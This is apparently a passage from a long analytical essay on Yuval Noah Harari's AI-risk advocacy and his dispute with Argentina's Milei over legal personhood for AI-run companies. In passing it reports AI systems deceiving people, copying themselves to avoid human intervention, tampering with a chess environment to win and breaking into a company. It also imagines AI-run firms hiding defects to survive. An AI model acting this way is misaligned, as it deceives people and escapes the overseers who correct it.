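AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Harari has gained acceptance among these researchers since 2023. One sign of this is his distinguished research fellowship at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. The fellowship does not make him a technical researcher.

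In March 2023 Harari signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the 2023 talk he instead wanted governments to ban the *release* of powerful new AI tools until they were safe, and said that research could continue, just as laboratories study viruses without releasing them. At CogX that year he again separated development from deployment. The virus comparison also points to a risk in continuing research, because viruses sometimes escape from laboratories and AI agents have now escaped from tests.

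A year later Harari was one of 25 authors of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists. The paper describes how an autonomous system with undesirable goals might win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision makers and copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention. It calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

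Harari's popular version keeps much of this. His AI also deceives people and gains money and influence, and it doesn't need consciousness to do so. But he leaves out how an AI comes to have the wrong goal. Researchers worry that developers cannot specify exactly what they want, and that training rewards behavior that merely looks good to the people grading it. Suppose a company trains a customer-service AI to raise satisfaction scores, and the AI learns to promise refunds that it never issues. It is pursuing the wrong goal and misleading people, even though it has no desire to live. At Davos, Harari instead explained AI deception through evolution, saying that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. That explanation draws attention to a survival instinct and away from the training process, where engineers could do something about the problem.

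Harari's emphasis on institutions has a counterpart in the research. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any system revolting. Each replacement might look sensible. For example, a bank that refused to use better loan software would lose customers to one that used it. Harari's bureaucrat illustrates this kind of loss of control better than his mercenary does.

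In October 2025 Harari signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from the Future of Life Institute. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Three months later he appeared at Bloomberg House in Davos with the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder. They distinguished between people controlling AI and AI behaving well, since an AI boss who treats people kindly is still in charge of them. The letter, the statement and the Davos event all connect Harari to one organization, so they are weaker evidence of his standing across the field than three independent invitations would be.

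By October 2026 his position was milder than that of the 2023 letter. Asked in London whether AI development should stop or pause, he said that this was "obviously not what we advocate", because AI can do so much good in medicine and transport. He opposes the race to superintelligence. These positions are consistent in principle, but a laboratory may not be able to pursue the benefits without also moving toward superintelligence. A company that improves a general model's reasoning to diagnose rare diseases also improves its reasoning on other subjects.

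Harari's timeline tends to become more definite when others repeat it. ИноСМИ introduced the August interview with the warning that humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028. El Mostrador's headline quoted a vaguer statement, that by 2028 "we could have crossed some critical thresholds". When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him in London how much time was left, he said nobody has any idea.

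### The 10 percent plane crash

Harari's March 2023 New York Times essay with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a related case. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, quotes its warning that AI's command of language lets it "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization." The essay opened by asking whether readers would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it told them there was a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone. It then said that, in a 2022 survey of over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, half put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or more.

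The research group AI Impacts conducted the survey, contacting about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 responded, but they did not all get the same questions. In *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that only 162 people had answered the question behind the claim. Half of that is 81 people, but a reader of the essay would have assumed at least 350.

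The wording also mattered. Those 162 people gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another group, asked about the chance that AI advances would cause it in any way, gave a median of 5 percent. The broader question should have produced the higher number, since it includes every case that the narrower one covers. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain some of the gap, but a figure that halves when the question becomes broader is too unstable to be the basis of an opening paragraph. The airplane comparison makes the figure look even more reliable, because engineers know the plane they have built, while the respondents were guessing about systems that nobody had built yet.

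*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much larger follow-up by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The essay's figure of "half" was near the top of that range, and its broad claim that a large share of researchers took the risk seriously was right. But it exaggerated how many researchers the figure was based on and how precisely they could estimate the risk.

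### Uptake and public fear

The clearest adopters of Harari's argument are writers. In *HARARI’S 2030s* (2026), the philosopher Slavoj Žižek accepts Harari's premise that language is becoming an agent independent of the humans who used it, though he thinks the world of 2030 will surprise Harari's followers too. Neely credits Harari and turns his idea of a habitat into advice for company boards. There are no well-documented cases of heads of government calling AI "an agent, not a tool" or "an alien intelligence" and crediting Harari.

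A politician's use of "agent" or "alien intelligence" is weak evidence of Harari's influence unless the politician credits him. "Agent" has been a standard term in AI textbooks since the 1990s, and technology companies now sell products under that name, so a minister could have picked it up from them. "Alien intelligence" sounds more distinctive, but Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, suggested the same reading of the letters AI in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* in 2015. Repeating Harari's comparison of AI to a knife that chooses between cutting salad and committing murder would be much stronger evidence.

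The American public is worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, reported in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

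The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The rise matches Harari's message, and he published both of his essays in those months, but the polling cannot show that he caused the worry. During the same period, ChatGPT reached a mass audience, the pause letter made headlines and Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous, a difference that Harari's fame does not obviously explain. To isolate his effect, researchers would have to show his Davos talk to a random half of a large group and compare the two halves some weeks later.

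## The campaign against legal personhood for AI

In July 2023, before he campaigned against legal personhood, Harari called for a law against "fake humans", meaning bots that pass as people. Speaking at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva, he compared the bots to counterfeit money. States punish counterfeiters harshly because people stop trusting money once too many fakes circulate, and Harari expected trust between people to collapse in the same way. He wanted prison sentences, including for executives whose platforms failed to keep the bots out.

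Legislators have adopted a milder rule. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, and regulators can fine those that don't. The European Commission had put a similar duty in its first draft of the Act in April 2021, and a California law has restricted undisclosed bots in sales and elections since 2019, so Harari was supporting an idea already in circulation. Neither law includes prison for executives, the part of the proposal most recognizably his own.

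Disclosure also does not address his later worry, because an AI that identifies itself as an AI could still own a bank if the law let it.

### A company without people

Legal personhood lets an entity own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Companies already have it. For example, a shipping firm with three human directors might have a warehouse and $2 million in the bank, both owned by the firm rather than the directors. The firm can sue a supplier that delivers rotten timber and, in countries that allow it, donate $50,000 to the re-election campaign of a senator who favors lower port fees. If the firm goes bankrupt, limited liability means its creditors can take the warehouse and the money but not the directors' houses. If the donation turns out to be a bribe, prosecutors can fine the firm, question the directors and send them to prison.

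If an AI agent replaced the directors, the firm could still own the warehouse, sue suppliers and donate to senators, and it might do all of this much faster. Prosecutors could still fine the firm or ask a court to dissolve it, but they would have nobody to question about the bribe or to imprison.

The legal person in this example is the company, not the AI. Harari tends to treat the two as the same, which matters little while the AI makes all the company's decisions. The distinction matters more when a court punishes the company, because dissolving a company does not necessarily affect the software that ran it.

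### From Davos to the Financial Times

According to Digital Watch, Harari told leaders at Davos in January 2026 to decide now whether AIs could hold property, sue and run businesses. In an interview there, he called for a global ban on legal personhood for AI. Sapienship then argued for the ban in its brief, "AI Agents Are Here: Leaders Need a Plan".

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt promoted the brief in a video, HITRECORD's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, in which he read out a statement by Harari, with full credit. In it, Harari predicts that millions of AI agents will buy property, donate to politicians and file lawsuits without human supervision. Gordon-Levitt added a reason of his own, that people will believe AIs are conscious long before they are. Harari's argument doesn't depend on this, since companies are legal persons without being conscious.

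The statement assumes, however, that an AI with legal personhood would be unsupervised. A legislature could let an AI run a company and still require a human to answer for it.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, gave Harari a concrete proposal to oppose. On 29 May 2026 his government sent Congress a bill to rewrite the country's companies law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would create "automated companies" that could operate through algorithms or AI without human employees. On 4 June Milei promoted the plan in a Financial Times article written with his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. He promised to keep AI unregulated, create the "non-human corporation" and keep taxes low. He wrote that Buenos Aires could become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail, as quoted in Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech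 firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026).

Harari answered in the same newspaper on 8 June. In the Italian magazine Internazionale's translation, *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), he recalls warning at Davos that governments might one day grant AI legal personhood, and says he never imagined it would happen only four months later. At that point, Milei had only announced a bill, and Congress had not passed it.

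### Harari's argument

Harari first points out that the new companies could do whatever ordinary companies do, including supporting political campaigns, with an AI making every decision. Milei had written that the companies could have human shareholders but would not need them. Harari concedes that AI-run companies might generate enormous wealth, but he objects that personhood is "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems, as quoted in Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026).

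He then argues that AI systems will break rules to reach their goals. He cites a 2025 study in which Palisade Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, had models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek play chess against a powerful program. When losing, the models often tampered with the game environment to change the result. Harari asks readers to imagine that the game is market competition and the environment is their country. The study is decent evidence that models will cheat to win, but it doesn't show that they could deceive tax inspectors. The attack on Hugging Face a month after his article is better evidence, because in that case AI agents broke into a real company.

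The most original premise is that an AI, unlike a human chief executive, does not fear prison. Chief executives want their companies to succeed and fear bankruptcy, but they care even more about staying out of prison. Harari adds that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI-run company, so an AI that saw it coming might do anything to avoid it.

From this he concludes that a country that recognizes such companies could end up ruled by them. Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, for introducing limited liability. Harari replies that in 1619 the company conquered the port of Jayakarta, now Jakarta, burned it and built Batavia in its place as the capital of an empire run for shareholders. He writes that Milei, who wants a new Amsterdam, may get a new Batavia instead. Historians call the Dutch company a "company-state", and Harari warns of an "AI-state" that would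 be even harder to overthrow.

### Milei's case

Milei thanked Harari on X the same day and promised a fuller answer, which his office published on 18 June as an official communiqué. Milei's original article had already explained why he thinks AI needs a new kind of company. According to AI Counsel's *Law, Updated, Plus Machine* (2026), he cited an American case, Sarcuni v. bZx DAO. A DAO is an organization that runs at least partly on software rules recorded on a blockchain. The court treated this one as a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable for all the partnership's debts, so someone with a few hundred dollars in a project could face a claim for millions. Milei argued that few people would invest in autonomous systems on those terms.

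The communiqué, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), opens by using *Sapiens* to argue against Harari. Milei quotes his description of limited liability companies as "among humanity's most ingenious inventions". He argues that personhood gives an organization its own net worth and gathers its legal obligations in one place, and that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, their victims have more need of assets they can claim. He therefore considers Harari's fears "an argument for legal personhood".

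That is a serious point, but it depends on how much money the company has. If an AI-run firm with $50,000 causes $5 million in damage, its victims can recover at most 1% of their losses, and limited liability protects whoever set up the firm. Without the company, the victims could have tried to sue the business that deployed the AI. Milei would make companies disclose their final beneficial owners, which helps. But he would also allow companies with no human shareholders, and it is not obvious whom those companies would name.

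Milei adds that humans also exploit loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing corporations after the accounting fraud at Enron. But American prosecutors sent several Enron executives to prison, which weakens his comparison. He promises that AI-run firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers commit wrongdoing, but an AI-run firm cannot serve a prison sentence.

Milei's best objection is that Harari contradicts himself. Harari says that punishment won't deter an AI, but also that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy. If an AI fears the end of its company, Milei argues, it should obey the law more carefully than a human executive who only risks prison.

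Each of them is right about a different kind of company. Suppose a healthy AI-run firm could raise its profits by a tenth by hiding a safety defect, with a one in five chance that a court would find out and dissolve it. An AI that cared above all about survival would refuse. Now suppose the firm will go bankrupt next month unless it hides the defect. If the AI discloses the defect, the firm will certainly be dissolved, and if it hides the defect, the firm has a four in five chance of survival. The same fear of dissolution would now lead the AI to break the law. Human managers of failing firms are tempted too, but the threat of prison gives them a reason to resist.

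Both also assume that the AI cares whether its company survives. In the law-firm podcast *The Personhood Predicament*, Katherine Forrest and Scott Caravello ask whether the public would accept shutting down the guilty agent and starting a new one as punishment. If the new agent is a copy of the old one, the punishment may change nothing.

Milei also makes a wider argument about power. He expects AI to make it easier to start a business, which would lead to more and smaller firms. He worries more about governments than companies, because companies must compete while a state has a monopoly on force. He compares his law to the shelter that Adam Smith and other Glasgow professors gave James Watt while he worked on the steam engine, and points out that the Industrial Revolution took two centuries. He adds that capital takes time to build and that firms cannot keep growing if nobody can afford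 what they sell. These are reasons to expect slower change than Harari does, but they don't settle who would hold power, since thousands of small firms could all run on copies of the same model.

Milei has the stronger historical argument about Batavia. The Dutch East India Company could fight wars, govern territory and sign treaties because the Dutch state had given it those powers, and an ordinary company has none of them. But Harari had also warned that AI-run companies could donate to political campaigns, which Milei's reply does not mention. A company that helps choose the government may gain favors that the law did not originally give it.

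### The government retreats

The government did not change course straight away. On 24 June Sturzenegger told the Senate there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe, as Gustavo Ybarra reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). The bill then stalled until the governing bloc revived it in committee in August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026).

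Ricardo Nissen, a company law specialist, called it "the consecration of cheating" at a committee hearing, according to ANDigital's *Drástica advertencia por la nueva Ley General de Sociedades* (2026). Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) noted that the automated company was by then one of the bill's most disputed features. On 19 August, iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the government had backed down. Companies that use AI in this way would need a responsible person.

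It is unclear how much Harari influenced the government's decision to give way on the point he had raised. The president had answered him twice, and La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) had linked his warning to the companies bill. But the government gave way ten weeks after his article and about a week after the August hearing. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) attributes the change to objections from the preceding weeks and doesn't mention Harari. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said the aim was greater legal certainty. A separate bill on the website of the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title, so Argentine politicians were working on the problem too.

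Harari may have helped the proposal's domestic critics by making it more controversial. Showing this would require a senator or minister to say so, or a committee record in which members use his argument. So far, the dispute is strong evidence that Harari has access but only weak evidence that he has had an effect.

The retreat may also be smaller than it sounds. Bullrich spoke of "physical" persons being responsible, but she also said the board would need at least one *legal* person, which can be another company, competent to control the automated systems. El Día reports that the change would rule out companies with no human participation, so humans would presumably have to run that second company, but that depends on the final wording. On 20 August the bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee, and as of early December 2026 there appear to be no reports of a vote since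 then.

### American state laws

Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three states acted before *Nexus* came out and well before Davos 2026, so neither the book nor the Davos talk can have prompted them.

Supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws against AI personhood had different concerns from Harari's. According to one explanation of the Idaho law, quoted in the California Law Review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, AI personhood could undermine natural rights, which come from human dignity and "the Creator—not algorithms". In Utah, Representative Brooks told legislators that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Both laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the environment. The sponsor of Utah's law wanted clear definitions, whereas Harari fears that AI-run companies will take power.

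Tennessee passed a similar law in early 2026, so Harari could in principle have influenced it. Forrest and Caravello review the state laws and pending bills but mention him only when discussing Argentina. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, has stalled in committee. It also declares that AI systems have no consciousness, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*.

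The Ohio bill would do more to address Harari's worry than the laws that passed. Idaho's law doesn't change corporate personhood, and Forrest points out that somebody could form a corporation whose only asset is an AI model and let the model act through it. The Ohio bill would bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and would make the owner or user who directed the AI responsible for any harm.

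Campaigners quote Harari more readily than legislators do. In *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute presents the case against personhood in Harari's words, including his image of successful corporations that have "no human behind". Brakel adds that a company can make thousands of near-identical AIs overnight, so giving each one political rights would wreck the principle of one person, one vote. Brakel is adopting Harari's argument, but his organization was already close to Harari. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, mentions Harari's call against AI personhood alongside Pope Leo XIV's warnings about chatbots and a later coalition that included labor unions and faith groups, but doesn't suggest that he inspired either.

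Most Americans seem to agree with Harari on legal personhood. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Harari, however, rejects the description of AI as a tool. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, it is impossible to tell whether he changed public opinion.

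### Who answers for the AI?

Some lawyers share Harari's fears but think a ban is not enough. *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, a post in the newsletter Future of Citizenship by a specialist in how the law identifies persons, agrees that corporate personhood fits AI badly, because the law created it to spread risk across a group of humans and an AI is not a group of humans. But a ban doesn't settle who is responsible when an autonomous system does something that nobody intended. Medieval courts could find a bale of hay guilty of falling on someone, while modern courts look for the bale's owner. The post compares AI to a bale of hay that is intelligent and acts by itself, and criticizes Harari for describing AI's growing independence at length without proposing a solution.

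Suppose a Spanish retailer rents an AI agent from a Californian company and tells it to find cheaper stock. The agent breaks into a competitor's computers to read its prices. The retailer never asked for a break-in, and the developer had told the agent to obey the law. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), Karsten Brensing calls cases like this "responsibility gaps" and treats legal personhood as a practical tool for dealing with them.

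A limited form of personhood might only let the agent hold an insurance policy and appear in court as a defendant. The competitor could then claim on the policy without first proving which human was at fault. Since this agent could not donate to politicians or buy property, much of Harari's case would not apply to it. The main risk is that the status would expand. Future of Citizenship suspects that supporters of bans fear this expansion, from a legal fiction that a court can withdraw to a legal identity like a human being's. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), by Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard, treats fictional personhood and legal identity as separate options.

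A legislature could also compensate victims without granting AI limited personhood, by making whoever deploys an agent insure it and pay for any damage, much as drivers must insure their cars. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she writes, non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Her history supports Harari's claim that a company without humans would be something new. But it also suggests that lawmakers should worry less about an AI's legal status and more about whether courts can hold someone responsible.

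Before a court can hold anyone responsible for an AI agent's actions, it has to know whose agent it was. In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach proposes a register of AI agents that would offer limited liability as a reward for joining and let courts set that protection aside in cases of abuse. AI Frontiers also recommends identity numbers and registration so that victims can trace harm to a responsible party. Forrest would wait before granting or banning personhood, because courts are only beginning to hear cases against AI developers. Waiting keeps more options open than a ban does, but it would not have helped in Argentina, where the government had already written a bill.

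Other critics of Milei reach Harari's conclusion with weaker arguments. Mauricio París, in *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), rejects full legal personality for AI because it lacks consciousness, morality and the capacity to suffer, but ordinary companies also lack all three and still have legal personality. Harari's argument about prison is better because it rests on something that human-run companies have and AI-run ones would not.

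Harari has said little in reply to the lawyers. Neither his Financial Times article nor the statement that Gordon-Levitt read out includes a rule for deciding who pays when an agent causes harm. The implied answer is that humans and their companies stay responsible, as they are now. Brakel says so directly, arguing that the law treats AI systems as tools and holds their makers accountable. Harari can't easily use that argument, because he has insisted for years that AI is not a tool. He could instead argue that a business should be responsible for its AI agents as an employer is for its staff, which would fit his view of AI and give the lawyers the alternative they asked for.
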